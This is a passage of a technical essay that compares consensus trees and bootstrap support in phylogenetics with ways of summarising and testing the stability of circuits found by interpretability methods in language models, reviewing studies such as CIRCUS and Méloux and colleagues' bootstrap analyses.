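A site needs one change if the tree contains the matching clade and two if it does not. In dataset 1, the best tree has the clades {a, b} and {a, b, c} and needs 16 changes. In dataset 2, the best tree has {a, b} and {a, b, d} and also needs 16. The strict consensus of the two trees therefore keeps {a, b}. However, the best tree for the combined data lacks {a, b}. It has {a, c} and {b, d} and needs 34 changes, while each of the other two trees needs 35. In each dataset, this tree needs only one more change than the best tree, but the strict consensus does not reflect this because it uses only the best tree from each dataset.

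Many opponents of consensus appealed to the principle of total evidence, which requires scientists to use all the relevant data. *Diagnosing Discordance* (Quinn 2019) describes the biologist Arnold Kluge's strict interpretation, under which all the data must enter a single step of inference and anyone who divides them must justify doing so. *Total evidence and misleading data* (Lecointre and Deleporte 2005) found that Kluge had used the term ambiguously from the start, sometimes for all the available evidence and sometimes for putting it into one table. A biologist who analyses each gene separately and then compares the results has still used all the evidence, but has not put it into one table.

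Quinn also objects that maximising the fit to all the data is dangerous when some of the data are misleading. Felsenstein showed in 1978 that parsimony can support a wrong tree more strongly as data accumulate. Separate analyses can at least reveal that one dataset disagrees with the others, which a combined analysis may hide. Quinn cites simulations by Talavera and Castresana in which leaving out uncertain sections of aligned genes helped several methods find the correct tree, even though those sections contained real evidence.

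Bryant replies that critics and defenders of consensus methods want different things. A biologist who wants the most parsimonious tree should optimise parsimony on the combined data, while one who wants to know where two datasets agree should use a consensus. He thinks problems arise when people treat a summary of trees as a new inference about history.

The 15 studies that Levasseur and Lapointe reanalysed suggest that consensus trees rarely contradict the tree from the combined data. Strict consensus never did, and majority rule did in only a few studies. This is weak evidence for strict consensus, though, because a tree with very few branches has few that could conflict with another tree. Strict consensus recovered on average only 20% of the combined tree's branches, compared with 52% for majority rule. Levasseur and Lapointe recommend running both consensus and combined analyses and checking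 whether they agree, as de Queiroz had proposed in *For consensus (sometimes)* (1993).

The same reversal can occur in circuits. Suppose a researcher splits the prompts into two halves and keeps the two highest-scoring edges from each:

| Edge | Score in half 1 | Score in half 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| y | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| z | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The circuits are {x, z} and {y, z}, so their strict consensus is {z}. Averaging over all the prompts gives {x, y}, which leaves out z, the only edge found with both halves of the prompts. Bryant's reply applies here too. The averaged circuit contains the edges with the largest effects overall, and the consensus contains the edge a researcher would find with either half. Reporting both circuits is more informative than reporting either alone.

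### Consensus among circuits

Both rules are easy to apply to circuits: a researcher runs circuit discovery several times, counts how often each edge appears and applies a cut-off. As with trees, a strict consensus can only lose edges as more runs are added. If 200 edges each appear in a run with probability 0.95, the strict consensus will contain about 126 of them on average after nine runs and about one after 100. A paper that reports a strict consensus of circuits should therefore state the number of runs.

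Circuits are easier to summarise than trees in one respect. Edges do not conflict as clades can, so researchers do not need a cut-off above one half. A researcher who wants to disable every route to a harmful output may consider a missed edge four times as bad as a false one, in which case λ is 1/4 and the formula gives a threshold of 20%. Biologists using the same threshold would have to choose between conflicting clades.

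Changing one part also disrupts a circuit less than a tree. Moving one species in a tree can break every clade between its old and new positions. If one run selects a backup attention head instead of the main one, only the edges into and out of that head change.

Edges that do not conflict may still fail to form a mechanism. Suppose three runs find the edge sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Each edge occurs in two of the three runs, so the majority-rule set is {a, b, c}, which no run found. We would have to test those three edges together to know whether they work. A majority-rule tree may also differ from every tree in the collection, but the proof above guarantees that it is a possible history. There is no similar proof that a majority-rule circuit performs the task.

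The consensus may not connect the input to the output. Suppose that all three runs find an edge from the input to a head H. In one run, H passes its result straight to the output, and in each of the other two, it goes through a different intermediate head. Every other edge then occurs only once, so strict and majority-rule consensus both return only the edge from the input to H.

The formula for the cut-off does not account for this problem because it adds up a separate penalty for each mistake. That is reasonable for trees, since a tree with nine correct clades and one missing is still useful. In a circuit, the harm from omitting one edge depends on the other edges. If a pathway has three consecutive edges, omitting the middle one makes the other two useless. Researchers can use the formula to decide which edges to report as well supported, but those edges may not form a working circuit.

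Interchangeable pathways cause the most serious failure. Suppose a network has three separate pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour, and discovery finds each one in a third of the runs. No edge occurs in more than a third of the circuits, so both consensus sets are empty, even though every run found a complete version of the mechanism.

More runs would not help, and by one standard criterion the empty answer is the best. Bryant cites a result by Barthélemy and McMorris that the majority-rule tree has the smallest total distance to the trees in a collection, where distance is the number of clades found in one tree but not the other. The same holds when counting edges instead of clades. If each pathway has ten edges, the empty set, which leaves out the mechanism altogether, differs from the three circuits by 30 edges in total. Any one pathway matches one circuit exactly but differs from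 each of the other two by 20 edges, for a total of 40.

A researcher who gets an empty consensus therefore has to look at the individual circuits before attributing the result to a lack of evidence. Chen and colleagues found two accurate circuits in GPT-2 that were almost entirely different, so a consensus of the two would contain almost nothing.

Agreement between circuits is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent trees, because repeated runs usually use the same method on the same network. A method biased towards the largest components will keep selecting them whatever the task. This bias could explain why an edge appears in nine runs out of nine. Chance clearly does not, since a random selection of 300 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would include any particular edge less than 1% of the time.

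### CIRCUS

Parekh's CIRCUS, which borrows the term "strict consensus", is the most direct test so far of consensus among circuits. It starts from an attribution graph, which traces how one prompt leads to one output token. The nodes include features like those in Anthropic's circuits, and each edge is weighted by the direct effect of one node on another. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it with one threshold for nodes and another for edges, each setting how much of the total influence to keep.

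Parekh prunes the same graph under B different settings and gives each edge an inclusion frequency:

s(e) = (number of settings under which edge e survives) / B

Edges with s(e) = 1 are the "core", edges with 0.5 ≤ s(e) < 1 are "contingent", and edges with s(e) < 0.5 are "noise". The core is the strict consensus. Parekh used three, five, nine or 25 settings. These numbers are all odd, so no edge can have a frequency of exactly one half, and the core and contingent edges together are therefore the majority-rule consensus, although Parekh does not use that term.

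The choice of settings can make the consensus trivial. Suppose that a strict setting keeps 600 edges, a medium setting keeps those and 2,000 more, and a loose setting keeps all of these and many others. The strict consensus is then the 600 edges from the strict setting, and the majority-rule consensus is the set of edges from the medium setting, so neither adds information. Parekh calls such settings nested and recommends crossing the thresholds instead, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many of their edges and another keeps many nodes but few of their edges. With nine crossed settings, the circuits from different settings had an average Jaccard index of about a third.

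Parekh tested the method on short factual prompts, such as questions about capitals, arithmetic and trivia, using 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. The main measure was influence retained, the sum of the absolute edge weights in the circuit divided by the sum in the full graph. Parekh compared the core with two other circuits of the same size, one made of the most influential edges that survived under any setting and the other of edges drawn at random from the same pool.

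| Model and settings | Influence retained by the core | Core beat most influential edges | Core beat random edges | Core identical to one setting's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 3 nested | 0.817 | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemma, 5 crossed | 0.822 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Gemma, 9 crossed | 0.808 | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Llama, 3 nested | 0.886 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
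| Llama, 5 crossed | 0.883 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, 9 crossed | 0.892 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With nine crossed settings, the core usually beat both baselines, but with five crossed settings on Gemma, it beat random edges on only 20 of 50 prompts. With nested settings, the core is just the circuit from the strictest setting, yet it won at least as often as the core from nine crossed settings. Beating these baselines therefore does not show that combining settings improves a circuit.

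Comparing the core with individual settings is more relevant. The best single setting for each prompt retained more influence than the core on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts, though the difference was never more than 0.02. Parekh answers that researchers cannot know the best setting in advance without a ground truth for each prompt. But influence retained is calculated from the graph itself, so a researcher who wanted to maximise it could calculate it for all nine settings and choose the highest. The better argument for the core is that it shows which edges do not depend on the choice of setting, and influence retained does not measure that.

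Parekh reports that consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of the circuits from all settings. This matches the analysis with three nested settings, where the core had 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union. About 6,200 edges were contingent, and 73% of the union was noise. When settings are nested, the core is the strictest circuit and the union is the loosest, so the ratio of 40 reflects how far apart Parekh set the thresholds.

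In an analysis with 25 settings, which combined five node thresholds with five edge thresholds, the core had roughly 180 to 265 edges and retained 72–74% of the influence. One setting was the strictest on both thresholds, so if tightening a threshold only removes edges, the core would again be that setting's circuit.

Parekh also used activation patching to test whether the core causally affects the model's output. For each of 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer, then measured how far the output shifted towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched to the core's by influence. Patching every node in the union gave the largest shift, 34.2, and patching the core alone achieved 57% of that.

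This is good evidence that the core contains nodes the model uses. It is weaker evidence for taking a consensus, because Parekh did not patch an equally small circuit from a single setting. Parekh reports the same difference between the core and the matched nodes, 17.8, in the summary of the analyses with three settings. If those analyses were the nested ones, as the core of 625 edges suggests, Parekh patched the circuit from the strictest setting.

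A high inclusion frequency also did not reliably indicate a large effect. The rank correlation between an edge's frequency and the estimated effect of removing it was only 0.29. Edges kept in all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of edges kept in only one, but the settings themselves select edges by influence.

The inclusion frequency also cannot be used as the p in Berry and Gascuel's formula. Parekh describes it as a frequency over the chosen settings, with no formal guarantee on the rate of false discoveries. Adding five very loose settings to a collection of five would move many edges from "noise" to "contingent" without any new evidence about the model.

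CIRCUS varies the pruning thresholds on one attribution graph, so every setting starts from the same prompt and edge weights. An edge could survive all nine settings for "The capital of France is" and still be missing from the graph for "France's capital city is". The nearest equivalent in phylogenetics is rerunning a tree-building program on one DNA table with different options. A clade that appeared in every run would not depend on those options, but the biologist still wouldn't know whether it would appear with a new sample of DNA.

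## What bootstrap support means

Biologists usually use the bootstrap to estimate whether a clade would appear again with a new sample of DNA. The bootstrap resamples the sites in the table they already have.

### Felsenstein's procedure

Felsenstein set out the procedure for a table with n sites:

1. Draw n sites from the table at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some sites will come up more than once and others not at all.
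2. Build a tree from the drawn sites, using the same method as for the original table.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Count how many of the trees contain each clade.

A clade's bootstrap support is the share of trees that contain it. Each resampled table, or replicate, has all the original species and as many sites as the original. A program can make a replicate without copying any DNA by giving each site a weight equal to the number of times it was drawn, so that a site with weight 0 is left out and a site with weight 2 counts twice.

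Take the made-up table of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Sites 2 and 3 favour the human–chimpanzee clade, site 4 favours human–gorilla, and the other two sites fit every tree equally well. Three replicates might have these weights:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Best tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Human–chimpanzee |
| Replicate 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Human–gorilla |
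| Replicate 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie between the two |

The table is small enough to calculate the exact result for infinitely many replicates. The human–chimpanzee tree is the single best tree in 62% of them and the human–gorilla tree in 19%. The other 19% are ties. If a program counts only the clades that all the tied trees share, human–chimpanzee gets 62% support. If it divides each tied replicate equally among its trees, the same clade gets 72%, so a published value depends partly on the software. Simmons and Norton (2014), in *Divergent maximum-likelihood-branch-support values for polytomies*, list this equal division among several practices that artificially inflate bootstrap support.

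Felsenstein drew sites rather than species because he regarded each site as a separate outcome of evolution on the same tree. With four species, a site can show any of 256 combinations of letters, and the tree and its branch lengths determine the probability of each. If sites evolve independently, the sites in the table are independent draws from that distribution. In a long table, the frequency of each combination is close to its probability, so drawing from the table is much like drawing from the distribution.

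The sites do not all have to evolve in the same way. Felsenstein imagined a biologist who picks sites at random from a pool of fast and slow ones, so the sites are still independent draws from one mixture distribution. He admitted that biologists often do not choose characters at random, for example when they include a whole group of skull measurements.

Felsenstein summarised the replicates in a majority-rule consensus tree and wrote beside each branch the number of replicates that contained its clade. He proposed calling a clade statistically significant if it appeared in at least 95% of the replicates.

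### Ten fossil horses

Felsenstein tried the method on ten species of fossil horse, using nine characters that earlier researchers had recorded. Ten trees tied for the most parsimonious, with 29 changes each. Four groups appeared in all ten:

- *Pliohippus*, *Merychippus secundus* and *Calippus*
- *Nannippus*, *Neohipparion* and *Merychippus*
- all six of these species together
- every species except *Mesohippus* and *Archaeohippus*.

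Felsenstein analysed 50 bootstrap replicates. The group of six species appeared in 47 of them, or 94%, while each of the other three groups appeared in only about two thirds. A biologist who looked only at the tied trees would have considered all four groups equally secure.

The tied trees agreed because they were all inferred from the same nine characters, so their agreement could not show what would happen if a few of those characters had been different. The majority-rule tree from the replicates contained all four groups but was not one of the ten most parsimonious trees.

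The 94% figure is rough. If one more of the 50 replicates had contained the six-species group, its support would have been 96%, above Felsenstein's threshold. Simmons and Norton cite Hedges's calculation that estimating a support value of 95% to within one percentage point takes 1,825 replicates. With 50 replicates, the margin is about six or seven points. Running more replicates reduces this noise but adds no evidence about horses, because every replicate comes from the same nine characters.

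### The rule of three

If no character contradicts a clade, a biologist can calculate its bootstrap support without drawing any replicates. Suppose c of the n characters define the clade and none conflicts with it. The clade will then appear in a replicate if at least one of the c characters comes up. Each draw misses all of them with probability 1 − c/n, and a replicate has n independent draws, so

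support = 1 − (1 − c/n)ⁿ

As n grows, (1 − c/n)ⁿ approaches e⁻ᶜ, where e is about 2.718. This gives the following values for a large table:

| Characters that define the clade | Bootstrap support |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

With three characters, the probability of missing all of them is below 5% in a table of any size, but with two it is above 5% in any table of four or more characters. Three uncontradicted characters are therefore enough for significance at the 95% level, which Felsenstein called the "rule of three".

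The first row also gives the share of the original sites that a typical replicate contains. *Phylogenomic subsampling and upsampling for efficient evolutionary analyses of big data* (2026), a paper on faster ways to compute support, puts it at about 63.2%. A typical replicate therefore leaves out more than a third of the sites, so a clade supported by only one site will be missing from more than a third of the trees, however reliable that site is.

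Felsenstein thought three characters would usually be more than enough when characters rarely mislead, but he found a case where they are too few. Suppose three species split at the same moment, so that no two of them form a clade, and each character is equally likely to support any of the three possible pairs. Three characters will all support the same pair with probability 1/9, well above the 5% threshold for significance. Four will do so with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, so he concluded that significance requires four characters in this worst case.

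### Felsenstein's own caveats

Felsenstein considered correlated characters the most serious difficulty. If 50 characters carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, the replicates will vary too little and support will be too high. Drawing 30 characters for each replicate would be better, but the biologist cannot know that number in advance. Felsenstein set the problem aside for the rest of the paper.

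A second difficulty is that biologists often choose which clade to test after seeing the tree. With 20 independent tests, one will on average look significant at the 95% level by chance. Standard corrections require knowing the number of independent tests, but the clades in a tree are probably correlated. Felsenstein did not see how to count the independent tests, so he left the 95% level uncorrected.

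Support values also apply to clades one at a time. If two clades each have 95% confidence, the confidence that both are in the true tree could be as low as 90%. *Using minimum bootstrap support for splits to construct confidence regions for trees* (Susko, 2006) addressed this by looking for whole trees in which every branch has reasonable support. In a tree of six mammals, the branch that grouped humans with cows and seals had 62% support. The main alternative, which grouped rabbits with cows and seals instead, had 30%. A second round of resampling, which required more than 10,000 trees in all, gave a 95% confidence region of three trees. None of them grouped humans with mice, so Susko could reject that grouping. The 62% figure alone would not have shown how the remaining 38% was divided among the alternatives.

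Felsenstein's last caveat is that the interval is around "the phylogeny that would be estimated on repeated sampling of many characters", not around the true phylogeny. The two can differ if the tree-building method is biased, because the same method builds the tree for every replicate.

### Three interpretations

Biologists have interpreted 95% bootstrap support for a clade in three ways. The first treats it as a measure of repeatability, meaning that a new sample of sites from the same species would yield the clade about 95% of the time. The second treats it as a measure of accuracy, meaning that the clade has a 95% probability of being real. The third treats it as the result of a statistical test, meaning that if the clade were not real, support this high would occur in at most 5% of datasets.

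Holmes takes a view close to the first in her 2003 review, describing support as the robustness of a result to small changes in the data. De Maio, Ly-Trong and colleagues (2025) state the first view outright in *Assessing phylogenetic confidence at pandemic scales*, writing that the bootstrap measures repeatability and not posterior probability. Simon (2020), in *An Evolving View of Phylogenetic Support*, lists several other definitions from the 1990s. In one of them, Swofford and colleagues treat support simply as the frequency of a group in the replicate trees. They avoided calling it a statistical test because a test would require biologists to name the group in advance.

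The accuracy interpretation is the hardest to apply to circuits, since a behaviour may have no single true circuit.

### Hillis and Bull's test

Hillis and Bull (1993), in *An Empirical-Test of Bootstrapping as a Method for Assessing Confidence*, observed that biologists commonly interpreted bootstrap support as the probability that a result was true, although Felsenstein had introduced it to assess repeatability. They tested both interpretations on parsimony trees, using simulations and a phylogeny created in the laboratory, so they knew the true tree in each case.

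Bootstrap support was right on average as a measure of repeatability, but it was extremely imprecise except for clades that almost every new sample would have recovered. Two samples from the same source could give the same clade very different support. Hillis and Bull judged bootstrap support "virtually useless" for measuring repeatability.

As a measure of accuracy, support was biased but usually in a safe direction. Clades with at least 70% support were usually real with a probability of at least 95%. They found this under three conditions:

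- All lineages changed at the same rate.
- The tree was symmetric.
- No more than 20% of the characters changed along any internal branch.

When rates differed greatly between lineages, or when so many characters changed that the data were almost random, support values above 50% overstated accuracy.

The 95% figure is also an average over all the clades above the cut-off. Suppose 100 clades have more than 70% support. Eighty of them have nearly 100% support, and all eighty are real. The other twenty have between 70% and 80% support, and sixteen of those are real. Then 96 of the 100 clades are real, but a clade in the second group has only an 80% chance of being real. A biologist who applied the 95% figure to a branch with 71% support would be too confident, even if all three conditions held.

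Other biologists turned the result into a general rule. By the time of Simmons and Norton's paper, Hillis and Bull's study had more than 2,000 citations, most of them to justify calling 70% support strong. Simmons and Norton examined 41 empirical papers published in *Molecular Phylogenetics and Evolution* from 2010 to August 2013, and 40 of them cited the study in this way. Some papers in other journals even equated 70% support with a 95% probability of being right, although Hillis and Bull had stated the conditions clearly. Simon, too, describes the cut-off as specific to the examples Hillis and Bull examined.

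### Support as a P value

Felsenstein and Kishino replied to Hillis and Bull in the same year. As Simon recounts, they argued that Felsenstein had never meant support to measure accuracy. They treated one minus the support as a P value for the hypothesis that the clade is absent, so a clade with 97% support would have a P value of 0.03.

A low P value does not necessarily mean that a clade is probably real. Suppose biologists test 100 proposed clades, of which ten are real. If the test detects eight of the ten and wrongly passes 5% of the other 90, about 12 or 13 clades will pass, and only 64% of those will be real. That percentage depends on how many of the proposed clades were real, which the P value does not take into account.

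In *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*, Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996) examined how well support works as a P value. They pictured a map where each point is a possible set of frequencies for the columns of a DNA table, and each tree has its own region. One point represents the true frequencies, the original table is another point near it, and the replicates are scattered around the table. A small move across the map changes the inferred tree only if it crosses a border between regions.

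The real map has far too many dimensions to draw, so they simplified it to a flat plane with two territories, one with the clade and one without. The estimate misses the truth by a random error, which has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Each replicate misses the estimate by an error of the same kind. If the border is a straight line and the estimate is a distance x inside the clade's territory, then

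support = Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For x = 1.5, support is 93.3%.

Now suppose the truth lies exactly on the border. The estimate's distance from the border is then a standard normal variable, which exceeds 1.645 in 5% of datasets. Since Φ(1.645) is 95%, support exceeds 95% in those same datasets. One minus the support is therefore an exact P value when the border is straight.

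The same model explains why support can look too low. If the truth lies 1.645 units inside the clade's territory, the estimated tree contains the clade in 95% of datasets, but average support is only 88%, because a replicate differs from the truth by two random errors and the estimate by only one. Critics called this gap a bias. Efron and colleagues answered that comparing the replicates directly with the truth is a mistake because it counts the sampling error twice. The bootstrap instead uses the known differences between the replicates and the estimate to learn about the unknown difference between the estimate and the truth.

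Their answer does not remove the imprecision that Hillis and Bull found. In this example, the middle 90% of datasets would give the clade between 50% and more than 99.9% support. A biologist has only one dataset, and no number of replicates will show where in the range it falls.

### Correcting for a curved border

One minus the support is no longer an exact P value if the border curves. Efron and colleagues compared a straight border with a circular one, keeping the estimate 1.5 units from the border in both cases. In the circular case, the region without the clade is a disk of radius 3, and the estimate lies 4.5 units from its centre.

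| Border | Bootstrap support | Confidence level from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Circular | 94.9% | 91.4% |

Support is higher than it would be with a straight border because the disk curves away from the estimate, so fewer replicates fall inside it. The confidence level is the probability that a new estimate would be less far outside the disk than the actual one, assuming the truth is at the point on the border nearest the actual estimate. The region beyond the actual estimate curves around the disk, so it is larger than it would be with a straight border. This makes an estimate at least this far out more likely, which lowers the confidence level. If the border curved the other way, support would be too low instead of too high.

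Biologists cannot see the border on the real map, but they can estimate its curvature with a second round of resampling that starts from a point on the border. If the border is straight, half of the new replicates should have the clade. In the circular case, 56.7% do. Efron and colleagues convert each percentage to the matching point on the normal curve and apply the correction

ẑ = z̃ − 2z₀

where z̃ comes from the bootstrap support, z₀ from the second round, and ẑ gives the corrected confidence level. Here z̃ is 1.64 and z₀ is 0.17, so ẑ is 1.30, which corresponds to a confidence level of 90.3%. The exact answer is 91.4%.

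They tested the correction, with one further adjustment, on genes from 11 species of malaria parasite. One pair of species formed a clade in 1,923 of 2,000 replicates, a support of 96.2%. To find the border, they took seven replicates that lacked the clade and mixed each with the original data until the clade was just about to appear. They then drew 400 new replicates from each mixture, and 54% of the resulting trees had the clade. The corrected confidence level was 93.8%, so the clade no longer passed Felsenstein's threshold.

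For another clade in the same tree, the correction raised support from 77.5% to 87.5%. For a third clade, in a tree built with a better method, it raised support from 60.9% to 66.2%. The errors therefore have no fixed direction, so a simple rule could not correct them. The correction takes about 20 times as much computing as ordinary support, but the two measures generally get closer as the number of independent sites grows.

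Efron and colleagues also gave limited backing to the accuracy interpretation. If every point on the map is equally likely to be the truth before anyone sees the data, bootstrap support is approximately the probability that the clade is real. They thought there were reasons to be sceptical of that assumption, which is about the frequencies of columns in a DNA table. Biologists don't usually express their prior beliefs about trees that way.

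### Where three trees meet

Susko later showed that the simplified map leaves out an important feature of trees. When an internal branch shrinks to zero length, three lineages split at once. There are three ways to resolve that split, so three territories meet there rather than two. In *Bootstrap support is not first-order correct* (Susko, 2009), he proved that support is therefore not a correct P value even to a first approximation, contrary to what Efron and colleagues had argued.

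The three-way split also suggests that support errs on the low side. If none of the three resolutions is real, then by symmetry each gets an average support of one third, compared with one half at a straight border between two territories. Support for a false clade will therefore reach 95% in fewer than 5% of datasets. Susko's examples likewise suggest that support is usually conservative, so a biologist who requires 95% makes fewer false claims than the threshold allows.

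This holds only if the biologist names the clade before seeing the tree. In *First-order correct bootstrap support adjustments for splits* (2010), Susko developed corrections that turn support into a proper P value for maximum likelihood trees. The corrections always raised the support of a clade chosen in advance, but often lowered it when the biologist tested the clade because it was in the best tree. The best tree contains whichever of the three resolutions did best on this dataset, so that resolution's support will tend to be high even if none of the three is real. Felsenstein's warning about choosing clades after the fact applies to most of the support values on published trees, because biologists found those clades in this way.

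### Testing the 70% rule where no clade exists

Simmons and Norton tested the 70% rule on simulated data for four species. Four species have only three possible fully resolved unrooted trees, so a poor search was very unlikely to miss the best one. They made 200 datasets of 15,000 sites each. In 100 of them, all four lineages split at once. For the other 100, they generated a third of the sites on each of the three trees, so that the evidence conflicted but favoured no tree on average. In both kinds, any strong support for one tree was a false positive.

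The table shows how often the standard bootstrap gave such support. The ranges cover several programs and models of evolution.

| Datasets | 95% support or more | 70% support or more |
|---|---|---|
| All lineages split at once | 0–5% | 24–39% |
| Conflicting evidence | 3.5–4.5% | 24–29% |

A support threshold of 95% gave roughly the false-positive rate expected at a P value of 0.05, or a lower one. A threshold of 70% gave false positives in at least 24% of datasets, close to the 30% expected if one minus the support is treated as a P value. Simmons and Norton concluded that biologists should finally abandon the idea that 70% support generally means a 95% probability of being right.

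These results are compatible with Hillis and Bull's because the two studies measured different things. Simmons and Norton measured how often strong support appears when there is no clade to find, whereas Hillis and Bull measured how often well-supported clades were real in trees that did have clades. For a given dataset, the proportion of well-supported clades that are real depends on how many of the branches in question are real and how easy they are to detect. Biologists rarely know this. The 70% rule is also a poor guide to the short, difficult branches for which they most need support values, because Hillis and Bull's favourable conditions are least likely to hold there. Simmons and Norton add that their simulations were favourable too, with plenty of slowly evolving sites and no missing data, so false positives may be more common in practice.

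They also found a much larger problem with a popular shortcut, the fast bootstrap in the program RAxML, which biologists generally ran with an approximate model of how rates vary between sites. This combination gave 95% support or more to a nonexistent clade in at least 92 of the 100 datasets of each kind. Neither the fast bootstrap nor the approximate model had this effect alone. The paper that introduced the shortcut already had 1,856 citations. Readers who saw "bootstrap support: 100%" in a study that used the shortcut would have had no reason to suspect that the number meant something different from Felsenstein's.

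### Current practice

*Evolutionary Genetics Is the Backbone of Genomic Epidemiology in Fungal Pathogens* (2026) says that bootstrap support is not the probability that a clade is true, and warns against treating it as interchangeable with Bayesian posterior probabilities. Felsenstein's worry about correlated characters still applies, because neighbouring sites in a genome are often inherited together and the standard bootstrap ignores this.

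Biologists still do not agree on a cut-off. Among papers published in 2026, *The structural history of Eukarya* counts 70% as strong support, while *Systematics of giant neotropical fireflies and their kin* calls 70–89% moderate and reserves "strong" for 90% or more. *Taxonomy and phylogeny of the epiphytic sooty molds in family Metacapnodiaceae* also requires at least 90%. The firefly study notes that support tends to rise with the number of characters, which a universal cut-off ignores, so it is better to compare branches within one tree than between trees.

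High support from a large dataset can also hide variation within the data. *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships* (2025) discusses clades with at least 95% support in the full data but lower typical support in small random subsamples of sites. For these clades, many subsamples gave less than 50% support. The researchers suspected that the evidence about each clade varied across sites.

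Some biologists think the usual bootstrap is too strict for their data. De Maio and colleagues study virus genomes from epidemics, which are so similar that a single mutation typically defines a clade with almost no doubt. By the rule of three, such a clade gets only 63% support and would need three mutations to reach 95%. They propose a measure that compares the likelihood of the inferred tree with the likelihoods of trees that attach the same lineage elsewhere. It gives the approximate probability that the lineage has the origin shown in the tree, and they have computed it for a tree of more than two million SARS-CoV-2 genomes.

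For a clade with one mutation, 63% is the right answer if biologists are asking whether the clade would survive the loss of a random third of the sites. The objection is that 63% is far too low if they are asking whether the clade is real and have good reason to think that the same mutation rarely arises twice. The bootstrap cannot use that knowledge, because it treats a rare, reliable mutation and a common, unreliable one as equally likely to drop out of a replicate.

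## Resampling prompts to get support for circuits

Felsenstein's procedure works for circuits if prompts take the place of DNA sites. A researcher draws as many prompts as the dataset contains, putting each one back before the next draw. The researcher then averages each edge's score over the drawn prompts and keeps the top edges as a circuit. After many repeats, an edge's bootstrap support is the share of these circuits that contain it.

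Resampling takes little extra compute when the discovery method scores each prompt separately, because the researcher can save the scores and reuse them in every replicate. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reused scores this way for an image classifier. Finding circuits from 1,000 random subsets of the images took about two seconds with saved scores and 17 minutes without them. ACDC keeps or removes edges one after another, so each replicate would need a complete new run.

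### How much circuits change

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to study EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. The tasks were subject–verb agreement, Greater-Than and indirect object identification, which requires the model to identify who receives an object in a sentence. They made 100 bootstrap datasets and measured the overlap between each pair of the resulting circuits. They did the same with newly generated datasets and, for two of the tasks, with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index.

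| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
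| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits with the same number of edges and a Jaccard index of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges. An index of 0.561 therefore means about 72% of the edges in one circuit are also in the other. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, which corresponds to about 89% shared edges.

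Only GPT-2 small's agreement circuit passes that test, and in a related analysis the same method found a circuit of one edge for this task. The index is erratic for small circuits. The Llama circuits for indirect objects had about seven edges in that analysis, and replacing one of seven edges lowers the index from 1 to 0.75. Using the same threshold of 0.8 for every circuit is therefore much stricter for small circuits than for large ones.

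The bootstrap circuits varied much more than those from new data, which is odd. Two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size from the same source, because the average score of each edge has roughly the same sampling error in both cases. The original and generated datasets probably differed in some other way. On indirect objects, for example, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts with bootstrap data but only 15% with new data, and resampling alone is unlikely to cause a gap that large. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that mechanisms are more robust to rewording than to sampling noise.

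They also kept the data fixed and compared seven variants of the discovery method in the instruction-tuned model. On indirect objects, a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit shared only one edge. On Greater-Than, a 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit shared three edges, which gives an index of 0.09. The index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one, so the difference in size explains part of the low score.

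In another analysis, Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. The most frequent edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, so the strict consensus would be empty. The majority-rule consensus would have 42 edges. These frequencies depend partly on which settings the researchers included, as they do in CIRCUS, so they are not bootstrap support.

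### What the average overlap hides

A mean Jaccard index describes a collection of circuits without showing which edges a reader can rely on. Suppose each replicate yields a circuit of 100 edges, and two circuits share 72 edges on average. Two very different situations fit this description:

| | Edges with high support | Other edges | Edges with at least 95% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable core | 72 edges appear in every circuit | The other 28 are different every time | 72 |
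| Even spread | None | 139 edges each appear in 72% of circuits | 0 |

The mean index is about 0.56 in both situations, but a researcher can report a core of 72 edges and ignore the rest only in the first, because every edge in the second is uncertain.

The average overlap follows from the support values. If edge e has support f(e), two independent replicates both contain it with probability f(e)², so the average share of edges in common is

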